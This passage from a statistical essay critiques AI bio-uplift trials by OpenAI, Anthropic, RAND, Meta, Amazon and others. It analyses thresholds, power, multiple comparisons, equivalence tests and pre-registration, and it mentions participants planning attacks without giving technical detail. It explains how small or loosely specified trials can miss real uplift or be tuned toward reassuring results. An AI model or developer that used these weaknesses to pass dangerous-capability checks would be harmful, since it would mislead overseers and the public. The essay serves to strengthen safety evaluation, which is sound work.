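When passes are rare, an exact test also needs several of them to reach significance, though a safety assessor might well want to know about even one. Suppose nobody in an internet-only arm of 25 reaches the threshold. If four of the 25 people with the model do, the one-sided Fisher p-value is 0.055. Significance at 0.05 requires five passes, a fifth of the arm, and a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons raises that to seven.

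The share of plans above a threshold can be a better measure than the mean when the question is whether AI helps people produce dangerous plans. Improving a plan from 2 to 4 raises the mean as much as improving one from 7 to 9, but only the second change produces a plan worth worrying about. The experts' mean gain of 0.88 could in principle have come entirely from poor plans that became mediocre.

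This advantage depends on the threshold marking a real change in danger, and nobody has shown that 8 does. OpenAI acknowledged that it was difficult to turn its results into a meaningful risk threshold and called for more research. Marcus called the threshold arbitrary and objected that the analysis threw away information. He added that the trial tested individuals working alone for a limited time, whereas a real group could take longer, work together and learn by trial and error. Someone who scores 6 in an afternoon might reach 9 in a month. He concluded that the threshold analysis is not reassuring.

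He is right about that, but the weakness applies equally to alarming conclusions, and his own most alarming figure comes from these counts.

### Were experts four times as likely to succeed?

Marcus wrote that, on one interpretation, experts were four times more likely to succeed at the formulation task with GPT-4 than with the internet alone. He found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media had noted this. According to his footnote, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it.

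So five of the 50 experts passed. If GPT-4 had made no difference, the chance that random assignment would put at least four of them in its arm is

$$\frac{\binom{25}{4}\binom{25}{1} + \binom{25}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} = \frac{369{,}380}{2{,}118{,}760} \approx 0.17$$

This is the one-sided Fisher p-value. Barnard's test in its usual form gives about 0.12, which agrees with OpenAI's report that the stage comparisons were not significant. With one pass in the internet-only arm, the GPT-4 arm would have needed six passes for the difference to be significant at 0.05 under Fisher's test, and ten for it to be significant at an alpha corrected for ten comparisons.

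The ratio of four is also imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 33. The counts are therefore compatible with GPT-4 halving the pass rate or multiplying it thirtyfold. One more pass in the internet-only arm would have reduced the ratio to two.

Formulation is also the most striking of ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 17% chance of showing a gap this large, at least one would show one 85% of the time. The true figure is lower, partly because few students passed anything, but a lopsided result in at least one of them is unsurprising.

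"Succeed" is also too strong, because these experts needed only an 8 to pass, and success meant a 10. The counts do not show that GPT-4 got four experts "over the hump", in Marcus's phrase.

The finding may still be true, and it points in the same direction as the mean scores. The larger trial that Marcus wanted would need about 75 experts per arm, three times as many as OpenAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 4% and 16%.

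### Why one plan can matter more than the mean

Marcus gave a better argument for looking at the top of the distribution, which is that a single malicious expert who creates a deadly pathogen would be enough for a disaster, even if many others fail. If a model raised one planner in 25 from a score of 5 to 10 and did nothing for the rest, the mean would rise by only 0.2 points, far too little for a trial of OpenAI's size to detect.

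It is tempting, then, to compare the best plan in each arm. Unfortunately the best plan is a poor statistic, for reasons that follow from how it arises. The best of *n* plans scores below *x* only if all *n* of them do, so if the scores are independent and each has a probability *F*(*x*) of being at or below *x*,

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = F(x)^n$$

For scores that follow a bell curve, this gives the values below, all measured in standard deviations of the individual scores.

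| Plans in the arm | Expected best score, above the mean | Chance variation of the best score | Chance variation of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The expected best score rises with the number of people in an arm. If 25 people use a model that doesn't help them and 10 people use only the internet, the model arm's best plan will still score 0.43 standard deviations higher on average. That is almost a point on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 2. Each of the 35 plans is equally likely to be the best, so the best plan comes from the model arm 25 times in 35, or 71% of the time.

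Even when the arms are equal in size, the best plan would come from the model arm half the time if the model were useless, so that result alone is not evidence of uplift.

The best score also varies more by chance than the mean does, about two and a half times as much in an arm of 25 people. Increasing the arm from 10 people to 100 reduces the chance variation of the mean by more than two-thirds, but that of the best score by only about a quarter.

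Errors in grading add to the problem, because the top-scoring plan is often one that the grader overrated. Suppose real differences in quality account for 70% of the variance in scores, and grading errors account for the rest. In an arm with a mean of 5, plans that scored 8.9 would then have an average true quality of about 7.7. Researchers can reduce this bias by having new graders rescore the top few plans blind.

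A workable compromise is to compare the average score of the top fifth of plans in each arm, which would be the top five plans per arm in a trial like OpenAI's. This average still describes the strongest participants, but it depends less on a single score and hardly favours the larger arm.

### How the mean and the best plan diverge

A model can raise the mean score but lower the expected best score if it also makes plans more alike. In the next illustration, both arms have 25 people and scores follow a bell curve.

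| | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected best of 25 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Share scoring 6 or more | 31% | 37% |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 16% | 16% |
| Share scoring 8 or more | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Share scoring 9 or more | 2.3% | 1.0% |

The same two distributions can be correctly described in three ways, depending on the threshold. The model appears harmful if the threshold is below 7, because it increases the share of worrying plans, but it appears protective if the threshold is above 7 and appears to have no effect if the threshold is exactly 7.

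A single trial would not reliably reveal this pattern. The arms' expected best scores differ by about half a point, but chance shifts each arm's observed best score by roughly a point, so the model arm would produce the better top plan in about a third of trials.

Scores could narrow in this way if a model supplied the basics that weak participants lack while steering strong ones towards a standard approach. The second effect may have appeared in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, where both experts and generalists found that the model kept converging on the same design however they prompted it. It is just as possible that a model would help most when its user asks good questions, which would widen the spread and raise the best score by more than the mean.

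### The best of many people and the best of many attempts

"Best of five" can mean the best of five people or the best of five attempts by one person or model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 uses the second meaning. It reports that Opus 4, working without human participants on two long virology tasks, had a "max of 5" score of 0.83 on one and a "pass@5" score of 0.720 on the other.

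The choice matters because Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as a sign that a model needed stronger safeguards. The best attempt on the first task scored 0.83, so the average may have been below 0.80.

Pass@5 usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others, pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

With human participants, the best plan from several people and the best of several attempts by one person depend on different sources of variation. Suppose scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.6 between people and 1.2 between one person's attempts, which gives a total standard deviation of 2. The best plan from five different people would average about 7.3. The best of five attempts by one typical person would average about 6.4, because repetition does not change the person's ability.

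The best plan from many people matters when many might try, and the best of one person's many attempts matters when that person is persistent. The second measure also assumes that the person can tell which attempt was best. It is often obvious when a laboratory experiment has failed, but not when a written plan is flawed. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Most uplift trials collect one plan per person, so they cannot measure how much a person's attempts vary.

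### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with running a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had run its own in 2024. It listed the trial in the Opus 4 system card, which used groups of 8 to 10 people. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric of key steps.

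| Group | Mean score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had set thresholds for the ratio of the means. A ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

This trial could not have reached the upper threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a mean score of 105%. The highest possible ratio of means depends on how well people do without the model, so a threshold for it makes sense only for a given baseline.

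The lower threshold was attainable, since 2.8 times the control group's mean of 25% is 70%. The Opus 4 group's mean was 7 points short. If the control mean had been 22%, the ratio would have been above 2.8, and in a group this small a 3-point shift could easily be chance. If the margins of ±13 points are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins of error, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include ratios above and below 2.8, but the gain in the mean is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

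Opus 4 raised the mean score a great deal. But Anthropic also reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures, errors that would each make a plan fail. Neither group produced a plan that would have worked, so the Opus 4 group did no better than the control group when judged by its best plan.

Anthropic gave more weight to the mean. It considered the ratio close enough to its threshold that it could not rule out the need for stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution. Other tests also contributed to the decision. The mean has an advantage as a warning sign here because it can rise as plans get closer to completion, even while none are complete. Zero complete plans out of ten is also weak reassurance, since the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

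### The Claude Mythos Preview trials

In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials of Claude Mythos Preview and used a different summary of the scores to judge each. In the first trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding, previously published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each for an error that would by itself make the procedure fail.

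| Who wrote the protocols | Protocols | Mean critical failures | Fewest in any protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 3 |

Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged about a third fewer critical failures than plans written with Opus 4.6, a clear improvement, but the best Mythos Preview plan was no better than the best Opus 4.6 plan. Plans written with Opus 4.6 may have varied more, as in the illustration above, or the best plans may have been equally good by chance, since both groups were small.

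The last two rows show the opposite pattern. Mythos Preview did slightly better on average without a human, but the best protocol came from a human using it. However, the human group produced 12 of the 17 protocols, so it would have included the best one about 71% of the time even if all 17 had come from the same distribution. This result is therefore little evidence that human guidance raises the best score.

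The group using Claude Opus 4.6 also averaged more critical failures than an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5, which averaged 5.6. Anthropic notes that conditions differed, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three.

Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group of six people. But no protocol was complete, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures. Anthropic had set its benchmark for a notable result at a mean of fewer than 1.8 critical failures (10% of the gates) in the group using the model, which averaged 4.3.

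A benchmark for the mean also implies something about the best plan. If every participant had the same chance of failing each gate, independently of the other gates, the means would translate as follows:

| Mean critical failures out of 18 | Chance that a protocol has none | Chance that at least one of 12 has none |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1.8 | 15% | 86% |

Under these assumptions, a group that only just met the benchmark would almost certainly include somebody with a workable protocol on paper, so a criterion based on the best plan would probably have triggered first. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 also looks more important in this table than in the means, because it makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, though still rare.

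The real relationship could differ in either direction. If the same people tend to pass every gate, flawless protocols are more common than this, as with a chain of stages. But if everyone misses the same two gates, the mean can fall to 2 while no protocol is flawless.

The second trial concerned new threats instead of known ones. Ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and several outside experts graded each plan. This time Anthropic based its benchmark on the best plan. One plan could meet it if graders judged the plan substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models. No plan qualified, and even the highest-rated ones had technical gaps.

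There is a reasonable case for this difference. The worry with a known procedure is that a model makes it available to many people, and the mean captures that fairly well. But a single capable group might be enough to carry out a new and far worse threat.

But if any one plan can trigger the rule, a larger trial is more likely to trigger it. If each participant has a 5% chance of writing a qualifying plan, the rule triggers 40% of the time with 10 participants and 72% of the time with 25. Anyone using such a rule should fix the number of participants along with the criterion. The trial also relied on graders to judge how much the model had contributed to each plan, which is a weaker basis for measuring uplift than a comparison with people who worked without the model.

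Separately, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to probe the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. Anthropic would take a median of 2 or more as a sign that the model could help with known weapons, and ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts (and no fewer than three) as a sign that it could help with new ones. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4, so the model met only the first criterion.

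### Later trials

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic repeated the scenario trial with five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The typical uplift and the best plan again supported different conclusions.

The same card describes an exercise in protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with a language-model expert. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if the two kinds of team were equally good. Every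 team had the model, so the exercise compares specialists with generalists and does not measure uplift directly.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and this time the specialists scored marginally higher overall. Anthropic noted that the strongest generalist team still outscored a specialist team on every measure. That comparison is very easy to win, because if all five teams were equally able, the best of the three generalist teams would beat the weaker specialist team on any one measure 90% of the time. Graders also could not reliably tell specialist and generalist submissions apart, which is more informative.

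The list of evaluations for Mythos 5.1 includes no scenario uplift trial, so the assessment relied more on ratings by experts who had probed the model. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated the model 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one rated it 0. The median rating is 3 and the mean is 2, a full level lower. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic for basing most of its judgement on panels that may have included fewer than ten experts.

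The pattern continued with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the model's system card for another exercise in which biologists wrote research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, but no report written with any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create new weapons, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it.

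## What a non-significant result shows, and which error costs more

OpenAI found no significant difference between the arms in mean scores, ranks or numbers of high scores. GPT-4 may have helped people little or not at all, or it may have helped them a good deal in a trial too small to show it. To tell these apart, one has to know how much statistical power the trial had.

### What 25 people per arm could show

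For a one-sided comparison of two arms with *n* people each, power is roughly

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2} - z_\alpha\right)$$

where *d* is the true standardised effect, $z_\alpha$ is the cut-off on the standard bell curve for the chosen alpha, and Φ gives the share of the curve below a point. With 25 people per arm, a true effect of 0.5 puts the expected test result at about 1.77. The cut-off for an alpha of 0.05 is 1.645, so the trial would detect the effect only slightly more than half the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers alpha and so raises the cut-off:

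| Alpha | Tests in the family | True effect needed for 80% power | Chance of missing an effect of 0.5 | People per arm for 80% power at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 | 45% | 50 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.97 | 79% | 94 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 1.1 | 91% | 124 |

The last row is the most likely match for OpenAI's tests. If scores in one stage have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier illustrations, the effect of 1.1 in that row is a gain of 2.2 points, two and a half times the experts' average gain. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected".

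Even if GPT-4 had given experts moderate help, raising their accuracy by half a standard deviation in all five stages, the study would probably have found no significant effect. The chance that no stage would reach significance at the 0.001 level is 61% if the stages are independent, and it rises towards 91% as they become more correlated.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. An observed effect must be at least 0.92 to be significant at the 0.001 level, so if the true effect is 0.5, any significant result overstates it by more than 80%.

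Marcus wrote in 2024 that one cannot prove a null hypothesis, that 25 people per condition was a very small sample, and that a larger one would probably have removed any doubt about significance. Walsh agreed that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants, and the arithmetic is right. If participants' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.33, as in the earlier illustration, even the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant at 0.05 with about 150 people per arm.

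But a larger trial might not have found the same differences. If GPT-4 did nothing for students, the measured gain would probably have shrunk towards zero as more of them took part. The small sample means that the trial left the question open, but it gives no reason to think that a larger trial would have shown an effect or ruled one out.

### "At most a mild uplift"

OpenAI's headline phrase, "at most a mild uplift", claims an upper limit on the effect. A non-significant test shows only that no uplift was detected, so it cannot establish that limit. Doing so takes a confidence interval. A 95% interval contains every effect size that a two-sided test at 0.05 would fail to reject.

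The experts' average gain gives an example. In the earlier illustration (a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3), the standard error of the gain is about 0.375 points. The interval is then

$$0.88 \pm 2.01 \times 0.375 \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 1.6 \text{ points}$$

GPT-4 makes almost no difference to experts at the lower end, and at the upper end it raises their average accuracy by 1.6 points, or 18% of the scale's nine-point range. OpenAI did not define "mild" numerically, so whether a 1.6-point increase would still be mild is a matter of judgement.

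A multiple-comparison correction makes a claim of uplift harder to support. In this illustration, a single stage with a gain of 0.88 points has an ordinary 95% interval of about −0.3 to 2.0. Adjusting for 50 comparisons widens the interval to between −1.1 and 2.9. The correction reduces the risk of reporting an uplift that isn't there, but the wider interval also means that larger uplifts remain possible.

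Researchers who want to show that an effect is small can use an equivalence test. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider negligible. They then test the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. With an alpha of 0.05, they can reject this hypothesis and conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval lies below it. A full equivalence test also rules out an equally large effect in the other direction, but only the upper side matters for misuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect.

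For a margin of 0.9 points, a tenth of OpenAI's scale, the same invented spread gives these results:

| Cohort | Observed gain | Upper end of the 90% interval | Below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 1.51 | No |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.88 | Barely |

The claim "at most a mild uplift" would then hold for students with the standard GPT-4, but not for experts. If the model gave no help, a study with about 27 people per arm would have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is at most mild. If the true gain were 0.5 points, about 136 per arm would be needed. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, because someone who has already seen an upper limit of 1.5 can easily decide that 1.6 is mild.

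OpenAI was more careful in its discussion than in its headline. Although no result was statistically significant, it took the results to indicate that the research-only GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

In November 2026 Reflection drew a firmer conclusion from fewer people. Ten novices used Beam and ten others used Kimi K3, each with five hours to write a plan. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection warned that the study was small, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

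The trial had no internet-only arm, so it could not measure uplift directly. The conclusion is still partly defensible for Beam. If the lowest possible score is zero, people with only the internet could not have averaged much less than 0.4, which leaves almost no room for an observed gain in the mean. But the mean is weak evidence of how often a novice with Beam would write a good plan. As in the Claude Opus 4 trial, zero good plans out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. For Kimi K3, one of the ten novices scored far above the rest, and the trial cannot show whether the model was the reason.

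### Two null results from 2024

RAND published its trial in the same month as OpenAI's. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 three-person teams, or cells, had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member to write a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 of the cells. In each of four scenarios, one cell had only the internet and two also had one of two unnamed language models.

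Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined biological and operational feasibility by multiplying the two scores and taking the square root. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, so a high score in one area cannot fully make up for a very low score in the other.

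Cells with a model averaged 3.30 and cells without one averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point. They published each cell's score, which makes it possible to check what this means:

| Quantity, calculated from the 12 published scores | Points on the 9-point scale |
|---|---|
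| 95% interval for the effect of a model | −1.2 to +0.8 |
| Smallest observed difference that would be significant | 1.0 |
| True difference needed for 80% power | 1.4 |

The study would therefore have missed a true difference of 1.0 point about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be 1.4 points, a standardised effect of about 1.6, which is very large. Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Based on their scores, a two-sided test at 0.05 would need about 16 times as many cells for a difference of that size to be significant, and about 33 times as many for 80% power.

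The interval is still informative, because its upper end of 0.8 points is a tenth of the scale's range, a tighter limit than the illustrative one for OpenAI's experts. But the limit is this low only because the estimate fell below zero. That is partly luck, since one cell can move the estimate a long way in a trial this small.

RAND made a late addition of a cell with extensive experience of language models, which scored 5.24, against an average of 2.81 for the two main cells with models in the same scenario. Including this one cell in the model arm would raise that arm's mean to 3.52 and remove the whole difference between the arms. Mouton and colleagues gave good reasons to leave it out. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs also suggested that the cell's score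 came from careful reading of the academic literature rather than from the model.

The report concludes that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models of summer 2023. It also draws the much weaker conclusion that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The scores alone support only the weaker conclusion. The stronger one also relies on the chat logs, in which the researchers found no critical information that gave the model cells a meaningful advantage. Walsh quotes RAND as announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor, and he thought this might overstate the findings of a study that measured only planning.

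Meta's test is harder to assess. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes two-person teams with low or moderate skills that spent six hours planning a biological or chemical attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans at four stages, and Meta pooled the scores into one. It found no significant uplift overall, nor when it analysed the two model sizes or the biological and chemical scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried low risk.

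Meta mentions a "robust power analysis", but its account of the test omits the number of teams, the estimated effect and the effect size the analysis was meant to detect. Readers therefore cannot work out how large an effect the test could have missed. The subgroup results add little reassurance, because halving the number of teams raises the smallest detectable effect by about 40%. If the full sample shows no significant effect, its halves usually will not either, whether or not the model helps.

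The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends that developers make clear what an uplift study does and does not have the power to show. This also matters in laboratory studies, where so few participants can complete the tasks that a handful of people decide the result, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. In the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the number of participants who completed the tasks differed by only one between the groups with and without ChatGPT.

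Reviewers can overlook these limits when they summarise trials by whether the result was significant. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) listed the RAND and OpenAI trials as finding no statistically significant uplift, and concluded that the evidence suggested no meaningful increase in risk from the information current models provide. They noted the small samples, and argued partly on the grounds that information is only an early step towards an attack. But two non-significant results are weak evidence that an effect is absent. If the true effect were 0.5 in both trials, RAND's main comparison and any one of OpenAI's stage comparisons, tested at 0.001, would both be non-significant about 78% of the time.

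### Choosing alpha by the cost of errors

With 25 people per arm and an alpha of 0.001, the chance of a false positive is 0.1% and the chance of missing a true effect of 0.5 (a false negative) is 91%. The usual figures in medicine are 5% and 20%. OpenAI doubted that the 0.001 threshold struck the right balance. It wrote that false negatives make a tripwire less reliable, so they are "potentially much more costly than false positives" when evaluating a model's risks.

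Decision theory turns this concern into a rule, which is to choose the alpha with the lowest expected loss. Let π be the probability that the model has an effect worth detecting, and β the chance of missing that effect at a given alpha. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = (1-\pi)\,\alpha\, C_{\text{false alarm}} + \pi\,\beta\, C_{\text{miss}}$$

where each *C* is the cost of that error. Suppose there are even odds that the model has an effect of 0.5, and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. With 25 people per arm, and one false alarm as the unit of cost, the losses are:

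| Alpha | Chance of a miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | 4.54 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 0.99 |
| 0.66 | 1% | 0.40 |
| 1 (always raise the alarm) | 0% | 0.50 |

Expected loss is lower at an alpha of 0.20 than at 0.05, and lower at 0.05 than at 0.001. It is lowest at about 0.66, where the developer raises the alarm unless the model arm does noticeably worse than the internet-only arm. Treating every model as dangerous without running a trial also has a lower expected loss than testing at 0.20.

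This result suggests that relaxing alpha is not enough to fix a small trial. If misses are that serious and uplift is that likely, a trial with 25 people per arm can hardly be reassuring enough to rely on. Adding participants helps far more than relaxing alpha. With 100 per arm, the best alpha is about 0.13 and the expected loss falls to 0.10.

In a trial of OpenAI's size where an effect of 0.5 is as likely as no effect, the formula implies that the conventional alpha of 0.05 is optimal only if a false alarm is about four times as bad as a miss. An alpha of 0.001 is optimal only if a false alarm is about 50 times as bad, a ratio few people would defend for biological weapons.

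**Too many alarms.** The rule treats the cost of each error as fixed, but a warning system that is usually wrong loses its audience. Suppose developers test 100 models, 10 of which have an effect of 0.5:

| Alpha | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 0.20 | 8.2 | 18 | 31% |
| 0.66 | 9.9 | 60 | 14% |

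If staff learn to dismiss alarms because most are false, ignoring a correct one does as much harm as a missed detection. OpenAI's concern for reliable tripwires is therefore a reason to avoid a very lax alpha as well as a very strict one.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. OpenAI meant its tripwire to prompt further testing, which costs much less than cancelling a release. A developer could screen each model with 25 people per arm at an alpha of 0.20, then run a second trial, with 100 new people per arm at an alpha of 0.05, for any model that raised the alarm. A harmless model would raise the alarm in both trials only 1% of the time, and a model with an effect of 0.5 would do so 80% of the time. With only the first trial, run at an alpha of 0.05, those rates would be 5% and 55%. Testing a harmless model in this way would take 90 participants on average. The drawback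 is that more people would learn about biological threats, and OpenAI had tried to limit that number.

**Disputed inputs.** Nobody knows the cost of a missed warning about a biological weapon or the probability that a new model provides uplift, and the best alpha is very sensitive to both:

| Probability of an effect of 0.5 | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best alpha with 25 people per arm |
|---|---|---|
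| 50% | 10 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.015 |

A reasonable person could defend any of these rows, and someone who had already seen a p-value of 0.04 could pick whichever row gave the verdict they wanted. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, through delay and extra testing, while a miss mostly harms the public. A developer that sets alpha by its own losses will therefore set it lower than the public would want.

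*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the opposite, a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. It also advises researchers to plan for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 when they have no better benchmark. Detecting effects of that size at the 0.005 threshold, in a two-sided test with 80% power, takes about 170 to 300 people per arm. With OpenAI's 25 per arm, the same test would miss an effect of 0.4 about 92% of the time.

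A strict threshold makes sense when the claim is that AI makes people better at their jobs, because a false positive could lead an employer to adopt a useless tool. In a biosecurity trial, the claim that allows release is that the model provides no material uplift. A conventional alpha, however strict, does not limit the chance of making that claim wrongly. The alpha of the test against a margin does, because it limits the chance of declaring the uplift smaller than the margin when it is not.

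Switching to that test would also change a developer's incentives. Recruiting fewer people makes a reassuring "not significant" result more likely under the usual test, but a small trial usually fails to rule out a worrying effect under the test against a margin. A developer that wants reassurance would therefore have to recruit enough people to rule out such an effect.

### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

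A significance test doesn't measure how important an effect is, at any alpha. With 10,000 people per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 0.05 points would be significant at 0.05 in a one-sided test, though it would hardly change anyone's plan. In a tiny trial, a gain of 2 points could be non-significant and still matter a great deal if it were real.

One response is to require both significance and a minimum effect size. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They tested a pre-release model with 527 non-experts, who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some wrote a plan with the model, some wrote one without it, and some wrote one without it and then revised it with the model the next day. Experts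 scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the gain in a score was significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale's range, for both new and revised plans. Radiological planning met this standard, but biological planning did not. After the radiological result, Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider deployment.

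By this standard, the gain among OpenAI's experts would narrowly fail on size, since 0.88 points is slightly less than a tenth of a nine-point range. But the interval around the gain extends well above and well below the cut-off, so a pass or fail conveys little here.

The double requirement guards against trivial effects and flukes, but it makes real gains easier to miss. If the true gain is exactly 10% of the range, the observed gain will fall short about half the time, however many people take part. Requiring the same result for both new and revised plans makes a miss more likely. The comparison of new biological plans had 49 people with the model and 90 without, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations before any correction. A correction for 30 tests, for example, would raise the effect needed to about 0.7.

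"No material uplift" in biology therefore means that the observed results did not meet the standard. This is a weaker claim than that the true gain is below 10%. Suppose accuracy scores on the study's 11-point scale had a standard deviation of 2. Gupta and colleagues would then have needed an observed gain below about 0.4 points in the comparison of new plans to rule out a true gain of 1 point, a tenth of the range.

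## Fixing the analysis in advance and reporting it in full

Most of the choices described so far have more than one reasonable option, and someone who has already seen the scores can pick the one that gives the result they want. Pre-registration removes that freedom. Before the trial starts, researchers write down the primary endpoint, the family of tests and alpha, and file this plan with a registry that records the date.

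OpenAI describes no such plan in its 2024 report. If it had registered a single test of total accuracy at 0.05, pooled over both cohorts, the result in footnote C (assuming it refers to the pooled total) would have been the main finding. If it had registered all 50 comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, the report would have mentioned the significant total only in passing. People could still have argued about which plan was better, but they could have done so before anyone knew what result each would give.

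Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test without a Bonferroni correction. In the earlier illustration, such a test would need about 30 experts per arm for 80% power if the true gain were 0.88 points, and about 110 if it were half that. Planning for 110 is safer, because gains that attract attention in small trials are often overestimates.

A plan can also test for more than one pattern of uplift. Researchers could reserve an alpha of 0.04 for total accuracy and divide the remaining 0.01 among the five stages, at 0.002 each. The alphas add up to 0.05, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. In the earlier illustration, this plan would detect both a gain of 0.88 points in every stage (p = 0.012 for the total) and a gain of 2 points in a single stage (p = 0.0005). Testing only the total or only the stages would miss one of these gains.

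Registration does not improve a badly chosen endpoint, though. If OpenAI had registered the number of answers scoring 9 or 10, it would have had almost no such answers to compare outside ideation. Anthropic's upper threshold for Claude Opus 4 was a fivefold ratio of means, which was unreachable because the control group scored so well, no matter how early Anthropic had set it.

### The Active Site trial

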